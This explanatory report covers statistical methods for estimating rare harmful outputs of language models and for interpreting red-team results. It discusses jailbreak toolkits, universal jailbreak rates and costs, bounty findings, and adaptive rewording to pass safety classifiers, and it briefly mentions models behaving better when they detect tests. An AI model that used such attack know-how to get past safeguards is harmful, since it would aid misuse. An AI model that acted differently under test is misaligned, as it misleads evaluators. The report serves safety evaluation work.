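Jones and colleagues used a model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models, each before and after safety training. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer to each query, which they could calculate without sampling responses.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, though, and in absolute terms the average error was less than two percentage points.

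The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The straight-line method therefore tends to overestimate, but a developer who relied on a single forecast would still have about a one-in-three chance of underestimating the worst query.

A model can give dangerous help in many ways besides one specific answer. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled hundreds of responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Sometimes no query in the small sample produced the keyword more than half the time, but one in the larger set did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of those cases.

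Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates of harm instead of the probability of a specific answer. They split 7,725 rewritten requests at random and used 30% to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a request with an elicitation probability above a given level, τ. If *F*(τ) is the share of requests with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds τ is 1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but the task was easier than Jones's. The random split probably put rewrites of the same request in both parts. The formula also uses the observed shares directly, so it predicts no chance of exceeding any level above the highest in the sample.

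### Newer methods

Yang and colleagues extended importance sampling to much rarer events. Angell's method needs examples of the failure to make the altered copy, and these are hard to get when the failure is rare. Yang and colleagues instead trained the copy using a separate signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, and penalised the copy for moving too far from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in the simplest setting, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting the training.

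The estimates were still rough. With 128 responses per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates for these very rare events were within a factor of about 16 on average. That may be enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion. Each event was defined by whether particular tokens appeared in the output, which a program can check exactly, so the tests did not require judging whether a response was harmful.

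Liu and colleagues start many responses with the original model instead of an altered copy, and pause every few tokens. At each pause, they group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copy some from the risky groups and drop some from the others. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 unfinished responses look risky, so together they carry a weight of 0.01. The method might replace them with 500 copies that each weigh 0.00002, and keep 500 of the ordinary responses with the remaining weight. If 5 of the risky copies and none of the ordinary responses end in failure, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

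The original model writes every token, so a later change in the definition of failure does not bias the estimate. In the test where importance sampling's estimate was 58% too low, the versions of this method that grouped responses using the model's internal signals were within about 2%. Poor grouping makes the estimates noisier but does not bias them. But the efficiency gain was modest. On the story-writing task, the best version needed about half as many responses as direct sampling, and a version that grouped responses only by their current toxicity needed more than twice as many.

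Other researchers sample unusual inputs instead of unusual responses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* describes a method that finds the kinds of mathematics problem on which a model tends to fail, samples them more often, and then reweights the results to match the original mix of problems. For error rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, this gave standard errors of about 1% of the error rate. Direct sampling would need about 100 million problems to be as precise at the lower rate. The results showed that models with more than 99.9% accuracy could still differ in failure rate by a factor of up to 2.4.

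Such a search can also find no failures when some exist. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared estimators on very small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest events, importance sampling over inputs often found no failures and gave an estimate of zero. An older method that uses the model's internal signals tended to overestimate, while their own method was less biased but had more scattered errors. Which of these two was better depended on the penalty for underestimating. For a catastrophic failure, an evaluator may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

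*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies Jones's forecasting method outside language models and trains agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. It also warns that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures during testing. This could be dangerous if the failures are severe, for example when an agent can act on real systems.

### Models with closed internals

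The methods of Angell, Yang and Liu need access to a model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and the model's responses. The paper uses it to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model produce at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power.

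They start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that produce the longest responses. They then make variations of these prompts, accepting only those whose responses are at least as long as the shortest of the 100, until they have 1,000 prompts again. They repeat this, raising the threshold each time. Since a tenth of the prompts pass the threshold in each round, the overall probability is 0.1 for each round, multiplied by the share of the final set that reaches the target length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the target was 20,000. About 335 of the last 1,000 prompts reached the target, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts. If they had all been sampled at random, only about one would have reached the target. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was about 1 in 76.

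These estimates are rates for random prompts, not for ordinary use. A small open model supplies the vocabulary and a rule for combining tokens into prompts, and changing that model changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. The researchers checked their method against direct sampling on four combinations of open model and behaviour, and they do not claim it is accurate for much rarer events. The method suits response length unusually well, because a response of 8,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000. There may be no such steps when a model either refuses or gives dangerous instructions, and an evaluator would need a score that rises before the failure occurs.

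### When the forecast fails

Forecasting the worst query also requires the new queries to come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test the effect of a change in distribution, and they warn that attackers may adapt to the model. Developers can reduce the mismatch by sampling test queries from past conversations, though past conversations may not resemble future attacks.

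All these methods also depend on the grader, and with importance sampling a single grading mistake can greatly distort the estimate. In the first example, the copy gives harmless responses about half as often as the original, so each has a weight of about 2. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in a sample of 100, the estimate rises from 0.01% to about 2%. Sampling more responses would make such jumps smaller but would not remove the bias that false alarms cause when failures are rare.

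The straight-line forecast also assumes that the tail continues smoothly beyond the sample. Suppose most queries follow the line in the earlier example, which predicts that the model will fail 2.3% of the time on the worst of 90,000 queries, but 1 query in 10,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A sample of 900 has a 91% chance of containing no such query. Its ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary queries and could fit the line perfectly. The full 90,000 would contain about nine queries with the phrase, so the model would almost certainly fail 90% of the time on the worst query.

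More precise estimates of the 900 elicitation probabilities would not help, and neither would a better fit to the ten highest scores, because none of the 900 queries contains the phrase. The rule of three still applies if the queries are a random sample, but it shows only that fewer than about 1 query in 300 belongs to any such group that the sample missed. As many as 300 of the 90,000 queries could therefore belong to one.

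## What a red-team's successes and failures show

A random sample of queries will probably miss a very rare phrase that makes a model fail. Red-teamers look for such phrases, so they can find rare failures much faster than random sampling, but their results are harder to turn into a failure rate.

Red-teaming is an adaptive search, because each prompt depends on the responses to earlier ones. Suppose only one of 10,000 possible wordings gets past a model's safeguards. An attacker who tries them in random order will need about 5,000 attempts on average. If each response revealed which half of the remaining wordings contained the right one, the attacker would need at most 14. If every wrong wording drew the same refusal, the attacker would learn almost nothing and would again need about 5,000. The number of attempts therefore depends on how rare the failure is, how much the responses reveal,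 and how well the attacker uses them.

### Where attackers concentrate their effort

Experts begin with methods that have worked for them before. A test by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* from the nonprofit FAR.AI, shows the effect of this. They collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. The researchers tried both sets on four models, with harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it got past the safeguards on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

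| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The models, requests and grader were the same for both sets, so the difference between 6.3% and 77% comes from the choice of combinations. The expert relied on a few building blocks that usually help, while the program also drew many that make no difference or weaken an attack.

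The expert's and the program's combinations mostly worked better on the same pairings of model and domain. Across the ten pairings that involved a weaker model, their average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. But the expert chose from the same 67 building blocks as the program, so the test could not show whether experts find kinds of weakness that a program would miss. Timm and colleagues also fixed every prompt in advance and excluded adaptive programs, which query a model repeatedly and adjust to its responses. They describe these programs as powerful but often more complex and expensive.

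An adaptive program can make far more attempts than a person, and it concentrates on whatever raises its score. If a model assigns the score, the program will also find that model's grading mistakes, so people have to check the attempts scored as successes.

Public competitions bring in more people, and the organisers' rules influence what they do. Gray Swan has run 19 competitions since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for ways to get past the safeguards of leading companies' models. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 1,179 of them (26%) succeeded at least once. They had 157,308 successes in total, an average of about 133 each. Participants would have a reason to repeat an approach that works if a competition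 paid for every success, but they would move on to another model if it paid only for the first success against each one. Attack success rates could therefore differ between the two rules even if the models and their safeguards were the same.

Some developers also take reports from outsiders year-round. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. People report successes to such a programme but not failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the reports.

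### What a success proves

A confirmed, reproducible red-team success proves that the model can fail in that way with that prompt, model version, settings and type of access. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an existence proof and value it for revealing problems that nobody had thought to test for.

A red-team success doesn't show how often the failure happens in ordinary use. Suppose a red-teamer finds a prompt that draws dangerous instructions in 9 of 10 repeats. The prompt's elicitation probability is high, with a 95% interval from 55% to 99.7%. But the red-teamer picked the prompt because it works, not because users often send it. If one real query in 100 million is like it, this weakness causes about nine failures in a billion queries. That number could rise sharply if someone published the prompt, even with no change to the model.

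How often a prompt appears in ordinary traffic may hardly matter for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who knows that it works can send it at any time. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unmodified on the new model. Other jailbreaks stop working when a model changes. The expert's set contained ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, though in the other four domains the newer model had about as many or more. An evaluator therefore has to repeat old attacks on each new version.

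Successful attacks also differ in how much harm they could do. Anthropic notes that no agreed framework exists for describing the severity of a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues counted a response only if it gave specific, usable guidance for the request. They did not check whether the guidance was accurate or how much it would help an attacker, so their counts are better evidence of how well the safeguards worked than of how dangerous the responses were.

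### What an unsuccessful campaign proves

A campaign is one search, from the first prompt until the attacker succeeds or gives up. If it finds nothing, the model has withstood attackers with that skill, budget and access. Claude Fable 5 withstood all 1,500 combinations in FAR.AI's test, but they came from one toolkit, and a single expert chose the best third of them.

The random set supports a more general claim because a program drew it by chance from a defined space. By the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 draws means that the next draw has less than about a 0.3% chance of being a universal jailbreak. An attacker needs only one, and a space of 100 million combinations could still contain up to about 300,000.

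Kaur offers a way to measure how much an unsuccessful campaign should reassure anyone. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The campaign's discrimination is

$$\kappa = \left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio for an unsuccessful campaign. The logarithm converts it to bits, and each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

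Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then one ninth as likely if the model is unsafe as if it is acceptable (0.1/0.9), which amounts to 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. A reader who started with even odds would lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 responses rather than once in 1,000.

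Suppose instead that the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. This could happen if the team counts trivial rule violations as successes, or has access that no real attacker would have. The fraction is now 0.1/0.15, so an unsuccessful campaign provides only 0.58 bits and lowers the reader's probability from 50% to 40%. Even five such campaigns provide 2.92 bits, less than one unsuccessful campaign of the first kind. The success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't show how much evidence an unsuccessful campaign provides.

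Kaur's measure covers unsuccessful campaigns. For a successful one, the matching ratio is *q*₁/*q*₀, which is 9 in the first case but only 1.06 in the second, where a success is very weak evidence. Many real campaigns may be unlike either case. Suppose a team finds a well-hidden fault 30% of the time when it exists, and mistakenly reports one 0.1% of the time when it does not. A success then multiplies the odds that the fault exists by 300. A failure multiplies them by 0.70, which lowers a 50% probability only to 41%.

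### Counting campaigns and testing the testers

These calculations treat the whole campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains. An attacker who doesn't know the one language in which a model's safeguards fail will still miss the fault after 100 messages. If an evaluator counted 100 messages from the 0.58-bit campaign as 100 trials, they would claim 58 bits of evidence, enough to divide the odds by about 400 quadrillion. Kaur considers this the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the formula in their own favour. Even a new campaign by a second team is not fully independent if that team has the same training and tools as the first, because both may overlook the same things.

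The evaluator also has to know *q*₁ and *q*₀. Kaur recommends measuring *q*₁ with a positive control, a model known to have the fault. If a team cannot break the control, its failure to break a new model is very weak evidence that the new model lacks the fault. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models, but almost none report how often their red-teams break them.

Measuring the two chances well requires many campaigns. Suppose nine of ten campaigns succeed against the control and one of ten succeeds against an acceptable model. The estimates are 90% and 10%, but the 95% intervals run from 55% to 99.7% and from 0.3% to 45%. If *q*₁ were really 55% and *q*₀ 45%, an unsuccessful campaign would provide about 0.3 bits, not the 3.17 bits the estimates imply. When *q*₀ is hard to estimate, Kaur suggests using an upper bound on it, because that gives a lower bound on the discrimination.

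The control should also be about as hard to break as the models the evaluator is worried about. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test*, so breaking that model does not show that a red team could find a subtle weakness. The measured *q*₁ will be too high if the new model, unlike the control, detects tests and behaves better during them.

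FAR.AI's comparison has something close to a positive control, because hundreds of the combinations that failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A faulty toolkit is therefore unlikely to explain those two clean results. The evidence is weaker for biology, where the random combinations produced no universal jailbreak on any of the four models, and the automated grader missed a third of the successful attacks in a check against human labels. The ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 show that the toolkit can work in biology, but the clean biology results could still partly reflect a weaker test.

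### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability of success under a particular threat model. A threat model has three parts: a rule for what counts as success, a distribution of the goals that attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under, such as their resources and access. The probability also depends on how the evaluator combines several attempts at the same goal.

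They argue that a comparison of two rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate, be worth comparing. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measure its estimand.

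Validity can fail because the requests are not clearly harmful. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. The study reported that attacks about political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in that category, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might break it and answering two would not. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety. Validity also fails when the grader's errors differ between models or attacks.

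Comparing failure rates across types of harm raises a similar problem. If a model fails more often on cyber requests than on chemical ones, its cyber safeguards may be weaker, or the test's cyber requests may be easier to get through. Chouldechova and colleagues see no principled method in current practice for making the requests equally difficult. They would accept the comparison if both sets of requests came from real users, because the failure rates would then describe real use.

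An attack's measured success rate also depends on whether the evaluator used the same requests to choose the attack and to measure it. Suppose 100 attack templates all have a true success rate of 5%, and a researcher tries each on 50 requests. There is about a 70% chance that at least one template succeeds on 14% or more of them. A researcher who reports the best template's score will usually overstate its true success rate, and can correct this by testing that template again on new requests.

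### How repeated attempts change the rate

Many published attack success rates are shares of requests, not of attempts. A request then counts as a success if at least one attempt at it works. If *p* is the chance that a single attempt at a request succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the rate after *K* attempts is

$$A_K = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1-(1-p)^K\,\right]$$

where the average is over requests. The result depends on how the chances are distributed among requests. All three models in this table have a success rate of 1% per attempt.

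| Chance of success on each attempt | After 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% on a tenth of requests, zero on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 100% on a hundredth of requests, zero on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success against the first model but not against the third, which has a few requests that always work and no other weakness. A developer could repair the third model by fixing those few requests, while the first needs a general improvement. The two models look the same when measured by single attempts but very different after 100 attempts. The formula also assumes that attackers learn nothing from earlier responses, so an adaptive attacker may do better than it predicts.

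Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, a model from 2023. The new method had a success rate of 89% and the older one 31%. The comparison used 392 responses per request for the new method and kept the one that looked most harmful, but used a single final response for the older method. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

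Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each of the 160 requests, unchanged, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, at a setting that made its responses more varied. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%, also with credit for any success in about 50 attempts. The graders were not identical and some of the requests were harmless, so these figures are not a fair ranking. But they suggest that much of the apparent success of elaborate attacks came from the number of attempts. To show that an attack adds something, a researcher should compare it with the plain request, repeated equally often.

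### Gray Swan's chance of a break in one attempt

There is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them between models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI. Public measurements therefore use different units.

Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. It has results for 54 models, including these from November 2026.

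| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are success rates for people who are trying to break the model, so they do not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gives chemical weapons advice in 1.4% of conversations. They also don't give the chance that a determined attacker will eventually succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of breaking Astra's chemical safeguards within about 49 attempts and Neon's within about 12. If instead a few attacks always work and the rest never do, repeating the same attacks would not change the results. All three models have higher rates for biology than for chemistry, but that could be because the biological attacks in the test are better.

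Gray Swan uses attacks from its public competitions in its tests. These are more realistic than attacks a designer might invent, but people developed them against other models. A new model could do well because its developer has fixed the weaknesses that earlier competitions exposed, and still be vulnerable to someone who searches for new ones.

The competitions measure success per attempt, meaning per message from a participant. In November the rate was 2.8%. If every conversation had ten messages and at most one success, the same results would give a rate of about 28% per conversation. The weapons tests include attacks that take several messages, so their success rates are not directly comparable with the competition's. Within the competition, the rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. With 5.7 million messages, that range is too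 wide to dismiss as noise, although some of it may depend on which participants attacked which models.

### Reporting a cost instead of a rate

FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker would need $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The cost of breaking a model takes account of an attacker's persistence, which a success rate per attempt does not. If a model fails once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt costs a cent, an attacker will spend about $10 on average, which almost anyone can afford. Cost also lets us compare models from different companies. FAR.AI notes in its announcement that developers have usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its own predecessor, which doesn't show how they compare with a competitor's. An attacker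 can try another model if one refuses, so the cost of breaking the cheapest model may matter more than the average cost.

The $58 is what the researchers spent on random search against Grok 4.5, divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks they found. But an attacker needs only one, and has to make sure that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who goes through the combinations one at a time. The attacker tries each on 8 requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on 103 requests in total. The expected cost is roughly

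$$\text{cost} = c\,\bigl[\,8 + s\,(103-8)\,\bigr]\times\frac{V}{W}\times D$$

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, and *s* is the share of combinations that pass the first test. *V* is the number of combinations in the pool, and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests. *D* corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the working combinations are all different, and higher if they are variations on one idea, because variations are harder to find by chance.

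Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of the combinations pass the first test, and 1 in 50 passes both. On average, the attacker then makes 17.5 attempts per combination and tries 50 combinations, which costs about $44 if there are no duplicates. Skipping the first test and trying each combination on 103 requests would cost about $258.

The definition of cost matters just as much in the real results. For cyber attacks with Grok 4.5, the average cost per jailbreak found was $24. One reliable jailbreak costs an estimated $206 for an attacker who uses the quick first test and $954 for one who does not. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every such change that Timm and colleagues tried, so the costs are more useful for comparing models than as dollar figures.

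For a model with no successes, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues set *W* to 3, by the rule of three, which gives the figure of $14,200. That figure depends on the size of the search. If they had tested twice as many combinations without success, it would have roughly doubled, even with the same safeguards. It is also the same for every model and domain without a success, so it cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure is an average, so an individual attacker could succeed for less. If the average cost were exactly $14,200, an attacker would have about a 7% chance of succeeding within the first $1,000.

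The 75% threshold can also hide a weakness. If every combination worked on 70% of requests, the model would have no universal jailbreaks and would be placed in the most secure group. Raising the threshold makes a jailbreak harder to find, but it also lowers the estimated cost, because an attacker needs fewer requests to confirm a higher success rate. Neither problem affects the order of these four models, which stayed the same for thresholds from 60% to 90%.

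The price of an attempt is based on what the developer charges for using the model. If a company halved its prices, the estimated cost of breaking its safeguards would also halve, even if the safeguards stayed the same. FAR.AI says that its figures are not market prices and that they assume an attacker who already has its toolkit, so they leave out the work of building it. They also leave out the risk that the developer notices the attacker and closes the account.

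The cost also depends on the attacker's skill. At the rates in FAR.AI's test, someone trying combinations at random would need about 16 on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, but only 1.3 if they drew from the expert's set. The headline costs assume random search, so they overstate what an attacker with the expert's experience would pay. They also apply only to the first person who finds a jailbreak. Once that person publishes it, as had happened with the jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, other attackers pay only for the attempt itself.

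## Estimating how many failures red-teamers have not found

A red team can list the failures it found, but whoever decides on a release also needs to know how many it missed. Ecologists have a similar problem. A survey of rain forest insects catches common species many times and misses many rare ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites an estimate of 8.7 million species on Earth, of which biologists have discovered only 14% after two centuries of work.

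Ecologists estimate how many species an insect survey has missed by counting the species it caught only once or twice. There are probably many more to find if the survey keeps turning up new species, and few if it has caught every known species dozens of times. In red-teaming, each test corresponds to catching one insect, and each type of failure to a species.

### The Good-Turing estimate

The statistician I. J. Good published the basic method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next draw will be of a type that has not appeared before.

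Suppose an evaluator sends *n* independent prompts from one distribution and sorts the responses into types, with all acceptable responses in a single type. Now take one response out and compare it with the others. It is new to them only if its type occurred exactly once in the whole set. If *f*₁ types occurred exactly once, this is true of *f*₁ of the *n* responses. The next response is about as likely to be new as the one we took out, so

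$$P(\text{next response is a new type}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The estimate is slightly too high on average. If type *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the average value of *f*₁/*n* is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types, while the average true chance is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. The difference is small when *n* is large.

If 12 failure types each appear exactly once in 1,000 prompts, the chance that the next prompt reveals a new type is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%. The estimate is rough because it is based on so few types. If no type appeared exactly twice, an approximate 95% interval is 0.5% to 1.9%.

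Another model might also fail 12 times in 1,000 prompts, but in the same way each time. The Good-Turing estimate would then be zero, and the developer might need to fix only one fault. An estimate of zero doesn't prove that there are no other types of failure, because a type that occurs in 1 response in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample.

The evaluator also has to count the prompts that got acceptable responses. Suppose the 1,000 prompts produced 50 failures, 12 of them of types seen only once. The chance that the next prompt reveals a new type of failure is still 1.2%, but the chance that the next failure is of a new type is 12/50, or 24%. If a red team reports only the failures it found, readers can calculate the 24% but not the 1.2%.

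Neither figure is the number of undiscovered types. For that, ecologists often use a formula by the statistician Anne Chao, which also needs *f*₂, the number of types that appeared exactly twice:

$$\text{undiscovered types} \gtrsim \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

With 12 types seen once and four seen twice, the estimate is 18 unseen types. We would expect about the same counts if the model had 34 types that each occur once in 1,500 prompts. But the model could also have 1,000 further types that each occur once in 10 million prompts. The estimate would still be about 18, because those types would hardly ever appear in the sample, so the formula gives a lower limit on the number of unseen types.

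### Residual risk in software testing

Böhme applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for faults. A run that finds no faults cannot prove that none exist, so Böhme estimated how likely the next input was to reveal something new.

A species can be any behaviour the tester can identify, such as the path an input takes through the program. Suppose a fuzzer runs 10 million inputs, and five of them each take a path that no other input takes. The chance that the next input takes a new path is then about 5 in 10 million. If an input that exposed a vulnerability would also count as a new species, the chance that the next input exposes one is no higher than this. Böhme calls this chance the residual risk, meaning the risk that a vulnerability exists although the fuzzer has found none.

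When a test has found no failures, the rule of three gives a similar bound more simply. The ecological methods are more useful once there are failures to sort and count. They can also predict how much more testing is needed to reduce the chance of a discovery to a given level.

Residual risk in this sense depends on the fuzzer's inputs, which may be very unlike what people type. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (July 2026), Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas applied the same formula to users. If each draw is one user's experience of a test version, *f*₁/*n* estimates the chance that a new user will encounter a defect that no tester encountered. They argue that this chance matters more for a release than the number of defects, because ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen.

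They describe the estimate as an upper bound, but that is true only on average. In one of their simulations, a program had 20 equally common bugs and the sample held 25 encounters. The estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%. In individual samples, the estimate was at least as high as the true chance only 53% of the time. A developer has only one sample, so the estimate could easily be too low. A dependable bound needs a margin for sampling error, and Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point to existing formulas for calculating that margin.

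The method also needs a record of how many users encountered each defect. Public bug lists usually have one entry per defect, regardless of how many people encountered it. Every defect then seems to have been encountered only once, and *f*₁/*n* is 100%. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, creates the same problem if it pays only for the first report of each weakness.

### Two teams and their overlap

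Capture-recapture is named after a way of counting animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch another batch. The share of marked fish in that batch indicates what fraction of the population the biologists marked. Software engineers have applied the same idea to the faults found by independent inspectors to estimate how many faults a program contains.

Suppose Team A finds 40 failures, Team B finds 30, and 12 are the same. Team B has found 12 of Team A's 40, or 30%. If Team A's failures are a fair sample, Team B has found about 30% of all failures, so there are 30/0.3, or 100:

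$$N \approx \frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}=\frac{40\times 30}{12}=100$$

Here *N* is the total number of failures, *n*_A and *n*_B are the two teams' counts, and *m* is the overlap. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 failures, which leaves about 42 unseen. The overlap is small, so the estimate is very uncertain. An approximate 95% interval for the total runs from 65 to 130, so the number unseen could be anywhere from about 7 to 72.

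The calculation also assumes that each failure is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 500 failures, 20 easy and 480 hard. Team A finds 16 of the easy ones and 24 of the hard ones, and Team B finds 14 and 16. On average, both teams would find the same 11.2 easy failures and 0.8 hard ones, or 12 in all. These counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 42 unseen failures, but the true number is 442.

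The estimate can instead be too high if the teams specialise, because a chemist and a hacker may find few failures in common even when each has found most of those in their own field.

### Anthropic's automated system and its bug bounties

A comparison that Anthropic made in 2026 shows how much such an estimate can establish with real data. In February, the company set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties.

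Anthropic judged in October that it had met the goal. It had run an automated system on eight questions from its April to September bounties about biological weapons. The system tried each question against three generations of classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, which gave 24 pairs of question and classifier. Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and equalled it in the other, in 24 to 48 hours instead of weeks or months.

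This design compares the most serious jailbreak each side found for each question, so the system could win every comparison and still miss most of the weaknesses people found. To estimate how many weaknesses neither side found, we would need to know how many they found in common, but Anthropic's October announcement gives only wins and ties.

In November Anthropic published a longer account of the system, called Anvil. Its researchers sampled the human and Anvil transcripts and had Claude group the attacks into 54 strategies. According to a Chinese press report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), 30 strategies appeared in both sets, 18 only in the human testers' attacks and six only in Anvil's. The human testers therefore used 48 strategies and Anvil used 36. The capture-recapture formula gives a total of 48 × 36 / 30, or about 58, which would leave only about four undiscovered.

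That estimate is not a credible count of remaining weaknesses. The 54 groups are attack strategies, some much more effective than others, and one strategy might expose many weaknesses or none. Researchers can also give Anvil starting strategies, such as splitting a request over several messages or asking in a foreign language. People use these too, so Anvil's strategies would overlap with theirs even if neither had searched thoroughly, which lowers the estimate. A strategy that was rare in the full transcripts could also be missing from the samples.

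The overlap is better evidence of how well each search covers the other's strategies. Anvil had won nearly every comparison, but its sampled transcripts lacked 18 of the 48 human strategies. These 18 tended to be weaker (median score 0.38, compared with 0.65 for Anvil's six), but a developer who replaced people with Anvil might no longer test for them.

### Why language models are harder to survey

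Adaptive attackers do not draw independent samples. More than 84% of Anvil's sessions on cyber tasks included at least five consecutive attempts to find a wording that the safeguards would allow. Repeated attempts can distort *f*₁. If an attacker repeated every successful prompt once, no type would have exactly one success, and the Good-Turing estimate would be zero however many failures remained undiscovered.

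Böhme offers some evidence that adaptive search need not make the estimates unreliable. He tested them on a fuzzer that chooses new inputs based on the results of earlier ones, which he ran on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates became less biased and more precise as the number of inputs grew. But fuzzers work on a far larger scale than red-teamers. Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for some 50 projects when Böhme wrote.

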